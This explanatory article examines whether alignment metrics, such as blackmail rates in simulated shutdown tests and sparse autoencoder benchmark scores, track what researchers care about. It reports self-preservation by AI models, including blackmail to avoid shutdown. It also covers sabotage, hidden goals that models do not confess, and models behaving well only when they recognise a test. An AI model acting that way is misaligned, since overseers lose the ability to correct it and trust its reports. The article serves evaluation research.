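# Do metrics of alignment progress track what researchers care about, and how can that be tested?

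## What a progress metric is, and what a sparse autoencoder is

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. A progress metric is a number researchers use to judge whether their work is bringing them closer to their goal. In alignment, that number nearly always stands in for something nobody can measure directly or easily. The *target* is what researchers want to improve, and the *proxy* is the score they use in its place. The *tracking claim* is the hypothesis that work which raises the proxy also brings the target closer. It can be false even when the score contains no error.

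A clear example comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025, its researchers put language models from several developers into a simulated environment where each model could resort to blackmail to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 samples, according to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. The company then changed its safety training, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero. The natural reading is that the newer models are safer. The proxy is the blackmail rate, where lower is better, and the target is a model that does not act against the people it works for, inside or outside the test. The tracking claim is that training that lowers the rate produces such a model.

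Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) checked that claim in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account of the same work. They generated scenarios that closely resembled the test, kept the transcripts in which the model resisted temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of bad behaviour across three simulated temptations (blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on an automated audit that the training data did not imitate. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, matched the improvement on the test and did better on the audit, a difference that the test score alone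 would not have shown.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call this pattern *proxy-target divergence*: the proxy improves while an independently measured target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. When the target measurement is merely uncertain, though, it seems better to say that nobody yet knows whether the two have diverged. Every test of a metric depends on measuring the target independently. For a benchmark, Ulurmak and Kurban write the gap as |B − C|, where B is the observed score and C is the competence that the score should represent. Computing the gap requires a separate measurement of C on a comparable scale, which more data on B cannot provide. A second measurement that reuses the same test items, judge or selection rule inherits the proxy's errors, so the two can agree while both are wrong. If Kutasov and colleagues had checked their result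 only against new blackmail scenarios, they would probably have found agreement and missed the problem. Disagreement doesn't prove that the proxy is flawed either, since a noisy measurement of the target can diverge from a sound proxy by chance.

The audit is also a stand-in for the target, but a better one, because it is broader and the training was not modelled on it. Anthropic concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic autonomous action. A later follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes agents in new simulated settings altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, none of which the blackmail rate counts.

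### Why alignment has no equivalent of perplexity

Researchers in some other parts of machine learning rarely worry about this. During pre-training, for example, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and the standard score is *perplexity*. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

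Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that people who design model architectures can treat lower perplexity as if it were their goal, while alignment researchers have no metric they can treat this way. Perplexity is still a proxy for what the designers really want, which is something like networks that learn rich representations efficiently. A determined researcher could game the score, which would be an instance of Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise it), but Marks argues that this hardly matters in practice. For alignment, he gives the example of a method that stops reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but not sycophancy, where it tells users what they want to hear. Such a method would be useful, but it might or might not be progress on alignment. Researchers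 can probably trust perplexity more because they soon see their pre-trained models at work on many other tasks, so they would notice before long if the score stopped tracking usefulness.

Alignment researchers often cannot wait for that kind of correction. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as fairly well aligned and says the worry is about future models, which nobody can examine today. A commenter under Marks's post therefore distinguished a metric that can direct research now from one that researchers can still use once they have a dangerous system.

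Some failures are also hidden. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) recalls King Lear, who divided his kingdom by how much his daughters loved him, when they knew he was judging them. A model that recognises a test could likewise behave well only during the test. Asking the model may not reveal the failure either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models do not confess to when asked.

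Expert judgement is an imperfect fallback. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes much of alignment research as "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about empirical alignment research because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He still thinks it is harder to evaluate than a task where the goal is to raise a number, and that conceptual research is harder still.

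### Activations, directions and superposition

If a model's behaviour can mislead, researchers can try to look inside the model. Interpretability research aims to do this, and one of its core tools is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a language model's internal state in terms of a large learned dictionary. The goal is to describe the model in the concepts it uses itself, which need not be human ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, where a person would simply carry. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

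A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. The list at one layer is the token's *activation vector*, x, with d entries. Interpreting each entry, or neuron, separately works badly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

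A more promising unit is a *direction*, a fixed set of weights, one for each of the d entries. Multiplying each entry of x by its weight and adding the results gives one number, which measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, and SAEs rely on the working assumption that each feature has its own direction.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A model may still store more than d features by letting their directions overlap a little, which researchers call *superposition*. In the plane, for example, three features can be represented by arrows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is active at a time, the activation lies along its arrow, which identifies the feature. If all three are active at equal strength,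 the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works only while few features are active at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any two of them can interfere much less than in the plane.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, writes it as two steps:

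z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc compares the activation x with a set of learned directions, the vector b_enc shifts each result up or down, and the function σ turns weak results into zeros. σ is often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The output z has d_sae entries, usually many more than d. Each unit of the trained SAE, with its direction and its entry in z, is a *latent*. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's entry in z, sums the results, and adds a constant vector b_dec to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x.

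The three arrows in the plane make a working SAE with d = 2 and d_sae = 3. They are the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, every entry of b_enc is −0.5, and b_dec is zero. For the activation x = (2, 0), the dot products with the arrows are 2, −1 and −1. Adding b_enc gives 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so z = (1.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is x̂ = (1.5, 0), which has the same direction as x but is 0.5 shorter.

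Training adjusts the matrices and shifts to lower a loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE evaluations, give the standard form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z and λ sets its weight in the loss. In the example, the error is 0.25 and ‖z‖₁ is 1.5, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. Researchers normally also fix the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise training could shrink z and lengthen the columns to match, which would reduce the penalty without making z sparser.

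Shu and colleagues note that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. But a large λ removes information needed to reconstruct the input. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z.

Researchers then judge the trained SAE with a few standard measures. Reconstruction error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. Because it depends on the scale of the activations, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports explained variance, the share of the variation in x that the copy captures. If the activations have a total variance of 100 and the difference x − x̂ has a variance of 20, explained variance is 0.8.

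*L0* is the average number of active latents (nonzero entries of z) per token. An SAE that uses 40, 60 and 80 latents on three tokens has an L0 of 60 on that text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200. Their larger SAEs have about 65,000 latents, so in that range nearly all latents are zero on any given token.

*Loss recovered* measures whether the language model can still do its job with the copy in place of the original:

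(H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

All three symbols are cross-entropy losses on next-token prediction. H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when researchers replace x with x̂, and H0 is the loss when they replace x with zeros. Suppose that H_orig is 2.0, H0 is 10.0 and H* is 2.4. Then loss recovered is (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0) = 0.95. Despite this score of 95%, perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rises from about 7.4 to about 11.0. The score is high because zeroing the activation does so much damage that almost any decent copy does well by comparison.

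### What these measures leave open

Researchers can compute all of these numbers without knowing the model's features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they use them for this reason, since a language model's internals rarely have a known *ground truth*, a correct answer established independently of the metric. Good values can mislead for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1. It could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct all of them perfectly, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model.

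Problems also arise in less extreme cases, such as when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features. The usual sparsity penalty makes this worse. If the two features are at right angles and each has strength 1, an SAE with a latent for each has an L0 of 2 and a penalty sum of 2. An SAE that merges them into one diagonal latent reconstructs the activation equally well, with an L0 of 1 and a penalty sum of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged latent, even though the model has two separate features.

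*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. One common type of SAE reconstructed the data well but closely matched only 3 of those features. Nobody has such a list of features for a real language model, and we can't tell from a sparse, accurate reconstruction whether the SAE's latents are the model's own concepts or a different, convenient code for the same activations.

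## Stating what the metric is supposed to track

A claim that a metric tracks something usually contains several assumptions, which researchers need to separate before they can test it properly. For example, the claim that a lower blackmail rate means a safer Claude holds only if the rate reflects how the model tends to behave in the simulation, the model has the same tendency outside it, and training that removes this tendency also removes other harmful ones. The claim failed for the training data that Kutasov and colleagues modelled on the test, though their result alone doesn't show which assumption was false.

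### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they can't measure intelligence or personality directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the social scientists' word for such a quantity, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property its users say it does. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's original 1955 formulation has two core requirements. Different tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). For example, scores on several mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together. An honesty benchmark whose scores mostly followed general knowledge would fail the discriminant requirement.

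Correlations alone can't show whether a metric tracks its construct, since several benchmarks may share the same flaw. Researchers also need to check each step between the construct and the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a *phenomenon* (the construct), a *task* meant to bring it out and a *metric* that scores the answers. In its worked example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

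Each step can fail separately. A model may misread a problem it could have solved, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean poor reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about treating the scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, which requires a further inference that the benchmark does little to support.

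Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers deal with such problems. They selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, and a team of 29 experts coded each one. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Contested definitions were common among alignment benchmarks with targets such as "harmlessness".

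The later steps were often weak too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied partly on convenience sampling, where designers take whatever questions are at hand. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators tend to use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that answers them correctly may still fail when the arithmetic is harder. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

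These counts are approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. It mostly measures whether designers made a case for their benchmark. Scores from a benchmark without such a case could still be valid, but users would have no particular reason to think so.

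### Proxies of proxies

In safety research, the chain from concept to metric tends to be longer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Designers first turn an abstract concept, such as safety from misuse, into a set of scenarios or prompts. They then reduce the model's responses to a number, such as the percentage of harmful requests that it refuses. The number is a proxy for the model's behavior in the scenarios, which are themselves a proxy for the concept. Even an accurate number therefore won't track the concept if the scenarios represent it poorly.

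The review found weak points at both steps:

| What Yu and colleagues counted | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Test only for known, predefined risks | 170 |
| Look for entirely unforeseen risks | 2 |
| Rely on single exchanges with the model | 143 |
| Use pass–fail rates as the main or only score | 166 |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 |
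| Base definitions or proxies on an established framework or standard | 79 |

One author did the initial coding and a second checked it. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative. The imbalance between known and unforeseen risks is too large for a few coding errors to explain, but some of it is unavoidable because it is hard to write a test for a risk nobody has thought of.

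Yu and colleagues show how much the second step can hide by converting refusal rates into estimates of how often users would receive harmful content:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 80.6% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. In WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content made up 5.93% of the total and those involving violence or extremism made up 0.79%. At the benchmark's refusal rates, the requests for sexual content that the model didn't refuse would be about 1.15% of all requests (0.194 × 0.0593), and those involving violence or extremism about 0.12% (0.152 × 0.0079). That is almost a tenfold difference, even though the refusal rates are similar. These estimates are rough, because WildChat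 users aren't typical of everyone and a model may refuse real requests at a different rate from benchmark prompts. They also ignore severity, and a rare response that helps someone plan an attack could matter more than many of the common ones.

The target may also be ambiguous. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time. But when the researchers added illustrative estimates of how many teenagers use each product, GPT-5.6 Sol's potential burden of harm was about 14 times larger than Claude Sonnet 5's. A developer who wants to use the score has to decide whether it is meant to track how well a model answers one teenager or harm across the population.

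### North Stars and proxy tasks

Benchmark designers usually start with a concept and look for a way to score it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, sets out a procedure for researchers who instead start with a method and want to know whether their work on it is making progress. The team studies how neural networks work internally, and its ultimate aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work) to go well.

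That aim is too distant to guide daily work, so the researchers choose a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would bring it closer. They then choose a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the North Star. For example, if the team wants to catch an AI that is secretly working against its developers, one possible North Star is the ability to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. For a proxy task, some researchers can train a model to have a particular goal, and others try to discover it without being told what it is. Another North Star is the ability to detect deception, and its proxy task is to recognise lies that current models tell without special training, such as false claims about having run a test. The team has doubts about this second proxy task because researchers would first have to establish that the examples really are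 deception.

The conditions of a proxy task can matter as much as its goal. In one project that the team supervised, the North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For instance, a highly capable model might notice hints that it is in a training environment. For the proxy task, the researchers used data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They could have solved the task by deleting the cue, but that would have taught them nothing about cases where the cue can't be removed.

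To judge a proxy task, the team asks whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress on the North Star. This standard is hard to meet if methods that make no real progress also tend to succeed. Suppose you think a new method has a 50% chance of being real progress, and you expect it to pass the test 90% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. A pass then raises your estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. If a method without real progress would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises your estimate to 90%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely success is when the progress is real, which a researcher can estimate before running the experiment.

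A North Star is itself a stand-in for the ultimate aim, and this question doesn't cover how good a stand-in it is. A team could make real progress on hidden goals and still find that AGI goes badly for other reasons. Google DeepMind addresses this with a *theory of change*, an account of how reaching the North Star would help. Nobody can test such an account directly on today's models, and it depends mostly on argument.

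### What DeepMind learned from reconstruction scores

The team developed this procedure partly out of disappointment with its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had hoped SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other problems easier. Its main measure of progress was how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. By that measure the work succeeded, because the team found SAE designs that recovered more of the loss with the same number of active latents. The team also showed that nothing broke when researchers applied SAEs to the largest models.

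But the team says it learned little about whether SAEs could provide the representation it wanted, especially in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the technique. A perfect reconstruction would have been very informative, but nobody expected one. The team couldn't say what a smaller error meant if it was still well above zero, or how small the error had to be. Nanda, the team's leader, called these scores "pretty mediocre metrics" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the team published the procedure.

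Training a sparse autoencoder directly lowers its reconstruction error, so a better design will tend to have a lower error whether or not its latents match the model's own features. A lower error is therefore very weak evidence that they match.

The team began to ask what SAEs could do. For example, it predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. This was mostly false. Nanda says SAEs did well when researchers wanted hypotheses about something they didn't understand, but lost to simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, and it doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

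This account is a team's judgement of its own past, and nobody can test whether proxy tasks would have produced faster progress in 2024. It shows that an experienced team improved its reconstruction score for months without being able to say what the improvement meant, but not that reconstruction is unrelated to finding a model's features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a similar experience with newer designs and warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for practical tasks.

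### The claim behind sparse autoencoders, in four links

The team might have seen the problem earlier if it had written out what a better reconstruction was supposed to lead to. The following division of the SAE claim into four links is an editorial one and doesn't come from the SAE literature:

1. A model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions.
2. One set of directions is privileged, because it is the set that the model itself uses.
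3. SAE training finds that set.
4. Having that set helps safety work.

Even if each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole claim would have about a 41% chance of holding (0.8⁴).

Link 1 is the claim that an activation x is approximately a sparse sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ, where each f is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time. A concept that doesn't fit on a single direction would be evidence against it. For instance, a model might represent the days of the week as a circle, so that moving from Monday to Tuesday is a rotation rather than an increase along one direction. To look for such cases, researchers can train larger and larger SAEs, see whether the reconstruction error approaches zero or levels off, and check whether the remaining error has structure. DeepMind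 reports a significant error that does not appear to be going away. This is some evidence against link 1, but poor SAE training could produce the same result.

Link 2 is the claim that the model has a single *representational ontology*, meaning one set of basic units in which its internal representations are correctly described. This doesn't follow from link 1, which can be true of several sets at once. Suppose a model represents a positive amount as (1, 0) and a negative amount as (1, 1). One dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "amount" and (0, 1) for "negative". Another contains (1, 0) for "positive amount" and (1, 1) for "negative amount". Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. If half the amounts are negative, the first dictionary uses 1.5 latents on average and the second uses 1, so the combined units get a better sparsity score. But the preference for sparsity comes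 from researchers, and the model needn't use the combined units.

An experiment on the model could test which of the two descriptions fits it. If "negative" is a unit of its own, adding its direction to the activation should have the same effect on a temperature as on a bank balance. If the model uses combined units, the effect may differ between the two. If researchers tried many such interventions and the rival dictionaries always predicted the results equally well, that would count against link 2, because there would be no reason to call either dictionary the model's own.

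**Finding the set.** The most direct evidence against link 3 would be an SAE that misses features researchers already know are there. Researchers can test for this with artificial data, because they can design it so that links 1 and 2 hold. The SAE described earlier that matched only 3 of 3,200 known features failed such a test. For a real language model, researchers can train several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and compare their latents. If the latents differ, then either training doesn't find the privileged set or there isn't one. If they match, the SAEs may still have missed the set, because they could share a bias, such as the tendency to merge features that occur together.

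**Helping safety work.** Link 4 would be doubtful if researchers did a safety job no better with SAEs than with simpler tools. The natural test is to compare the tools on that job, such as finding a hidden goal or detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained directly on activations) at detecting harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods matched several apparent successes of SAEs. Nanda and Rajamanoharan are authors of both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent.

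Results about link 4 can mislead whether an SAE succeeds or fails. If it fails at a task, the problem may be link 3, because the SAE may lack the model's true features and a dictionary that contained them might have succeeded. If it succeeds, its latents may still not be the model's own concepts, since a latent that merges two features could point an auditor to the right document. Someone who only wants a useful tool can therefore skip the first three links and test usefulness directly. DeepMind takes roughly this position, and argues that even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a network should be judged by how much they help on tasks. But concluding that a model has no deceptive goal because no latent represents one depends on every link.

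Reconstruction at a given sparsity is mainly evidence about link 1. It is also weak evidence about link 3, since an SAE that reconstructs badly has probably missed something. It can't be used to choose between two dictionaries that both reconstruct well, and it gives no information about safety work.

### When a proxy silently stops tracking

DeepMind's procedure helps researchers choose a proxy, but it gives them little help in noticing when a good proxy stops tracking what they care about. The team acknowledges this danger. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but would miss strategic deception. If a team kept improving that detector, its rising scores would not reveal the problem.

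DeepMind recommends regularly *red-teaming* one's own proxy, which means looking for ways it could fail. Researchers should ask how the proxy could diverge from what they care about, what they would miss by watching only this metric, and what happens when they test on a different distribution (a different mix of inputs). If the proxy no longer tracks the North Star, they should adjust it or choose another. This is sensible advice, and testing on other inputs would probably expose the lie detector's faults. But DeepMind doesn't specify how often to ask these questions, who should ask them, or what result should make a researcher give up a proxy. The people who chose the proxy may be the least likely to see its faults. And when the North Star concerns future models, researchers can't easily get evidence about it that is independent of the proxy.

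Writing out the links between the metric and its target partly helps. If researchers state in advance what evidence would count against each link, they know which experiments to repeat when the models or methods change. They can also check some links even when they can't measure the target directly.

DeepMind also describes a useful precaution taken by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The team tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests by *steering* it, which means adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. The researchers could safely optimise the steering to suppress signs of test recognition, but not to change the rate of misaligned behaviour, because they wanted to use that rate as evidence afterwards. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, so the team had to investigate further. If it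 had selected directions for the amount of blackmail they produced, the two measures would have agreed and the team would have missed this discrepancy.

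## Checking the metric for noise, against random baselines and against known answers

Before researchers use a score to test a tracking claim, they need to know how reliable the score is. Suppose an old SAE design gets 0.09 on a test and a new one gets 0.17. The random seed might account for the whole difference, or an SAE with random directions might also get 0.17. Nobody can look up a language model's true features, so researchers have to check the test in other ways.

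### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, has become the standard suite of tests for SAEs. The team wanted to go beyond reconstruction scores and measure properties that people who use SAEs care about. The suite has eight metrics:

| Metric | What researchers do | What a good SAE achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the model's activations with the SAE's copies | The model predicts text almost as well as before |
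| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it | The predictions are accurate |
| Sparse probing | Train a simple classifier for a concept on one or a few latents | The classifier is accurate |
| Feature absorption | Look for cases where a latent for a general concept inexplicably stays inactive | There are few such cases |
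| Unlearning | Suppress latents that respond to biology texts | The model gets worse at biology but not at other subjects |
| RAVEL | Replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" | The model puts Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove latents linked to a misleading cue | A biased classifier stops relying on the cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove latents linked to one category | Only the classifier for that category gets worse |

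For sparse probing, researchers collect texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. They find the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups and train a classifier on those latents alone. If the classifier is accurate when *k* is 1, a single latent nearly matches the concept.

SCR starts with a classifier trained on misleading data. For example, all the doctors in its training texts might be men, so it can recognise doctors by their gender. Researchers set the *N* latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on texts where gender and profession are unrelated. Suppose the classifier gets 70% right before the change and 80% after, and a classifier trained on unbiased data gets 90%. Zeroing the latents has closed half the gap, so the SCR score is 0.5.

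For TPP, researchers train one classifier for each of several professions. They remove the *N* latents that matter most to one classifier and measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the classifier for nurses loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is the difference, 0.15. Both metrics depend on *N*, so "TPP top-50" means TPP with 50 latents removed.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with seven designs and found that gains on the usual proxies, such as reconstruction, did not reliably lead to gains on more practical measures. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE. It reconstructs each activation several times, from its first few latents alone and then from larger and larger groups, which encourages common, general concepts to appear in the early latents. This design did slightly worse than the others on the usual proxies but best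 on five of the eight metrics, and its lead in separating concepts grew with the size of the SAE.

Whether that would have been a mistake depends on the newer metrics, which are proxies too.

### Five properties of a good proxy

In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of its metrics: sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He left out feature absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning because it requires chat models.

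His audit asks whether each metric has five properties:

1. **It tracks the truth.** Where researchers know how good an SAE is, a better SAE should score higher.
2. **It rises during training.**
3. **It is repeatable.** The same SAE should get nearly the same score with any random seed.
4. **It discriminates.** Differences between SAEs should be much larger than the metric's own random variation.
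5. **It is consistent.** The ranking should not depend on a setting that is supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents in a probe.

A metric could have the last three properties and still be useless. For instance, the average strength of an SAE's seventh latent might be repeatable and differ clearly between SAEs without measuring their quality. Researchers therefore also need evidence about the first property, which is by far the hardest to get.

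### How large a difference has to be

To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same published SAE, with a different random seed each time. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and was trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model. Because the SAE stayed the same, all the variation came from the evaluation, which may, for example, sample different latents on each run.

He then worked out how far apart two SAEs must score before a researcher can trust the difference. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. If researchers knew σ, they could use the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than that only 5% of the time. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, called *s*. Chanin therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding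 value from a *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for that uncertainty:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For TPP top-50, the mean was 0.094 and the standard deviation 0.021, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083. If a researcher ran the test once on each of two SAEs, and this one scored 0.094, the other would have to score above 0.177 or below 0.011 to be reliably different. An SAE could score 80% higher without giving the researcher good reason to prefer it. Other metrics were much less noisy:

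| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (overall score) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Researchers can lower the threshold by running each evaluation several times and averaging. With *S* runs per SAE, the formula becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t also falls as *S* grows. This gives about 2.3*s* for three runs and 1.5*s* for five, so the TPP threshold would drop to about 0.048 and 0.031. (The paper prints 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which don't follow from its own formula.)

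These thresholds are rules of thumb. The standard deviations differed by up to a factor of two among four SAEs that Chanin tested this way. The 5% error rate also applies to one comparison at a time, so a team that compares many equally good designs should expect some differences to exceed the threshold by chance.

### Falling scores and similar SAEs

A repeatable score can still move in the wrong direction. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at many points during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, a common design that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. TPP top-50 fell during training for all four. SCR top-10, a standard setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens he analysed, that is a drop of about 0.09, roughly three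 times the smallest reliable difference for that setting.

Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad metric. This assumes that training improves an SAE's features, but the training loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. If the latents drifted away from the model's features while reconstruction improved, a sound metric would fall too. To tell a bad metric from an SAE that is getting worse, researchers need cases where they know the model's features.

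Researchers also tend to compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each, and scored all 12 SAEs at nine points in training. He then split the variation in each metric's 108 scores into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between points in the same training run. Only the differences between variants can help a researcher choose among them. In simulations of pure noise, those differences made up more than 20% of the total variation in fewer than one trial in a thousand.

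He examined 34 scores, many of which were the same metric at different settings, and only seven passed that 20% mark. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error and explained variance. The other three were RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one and with five latents. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

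Some of these failures to separate the four variants may be correct, since the variants may be about equally good and nobody knows their true quality. But a researcher who trains each variant once will still see a winner, possibly by chance. In sparse probing with one latent, a different variant won on each of the three seeds. That would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it illustrates the problem but adds little evidence.

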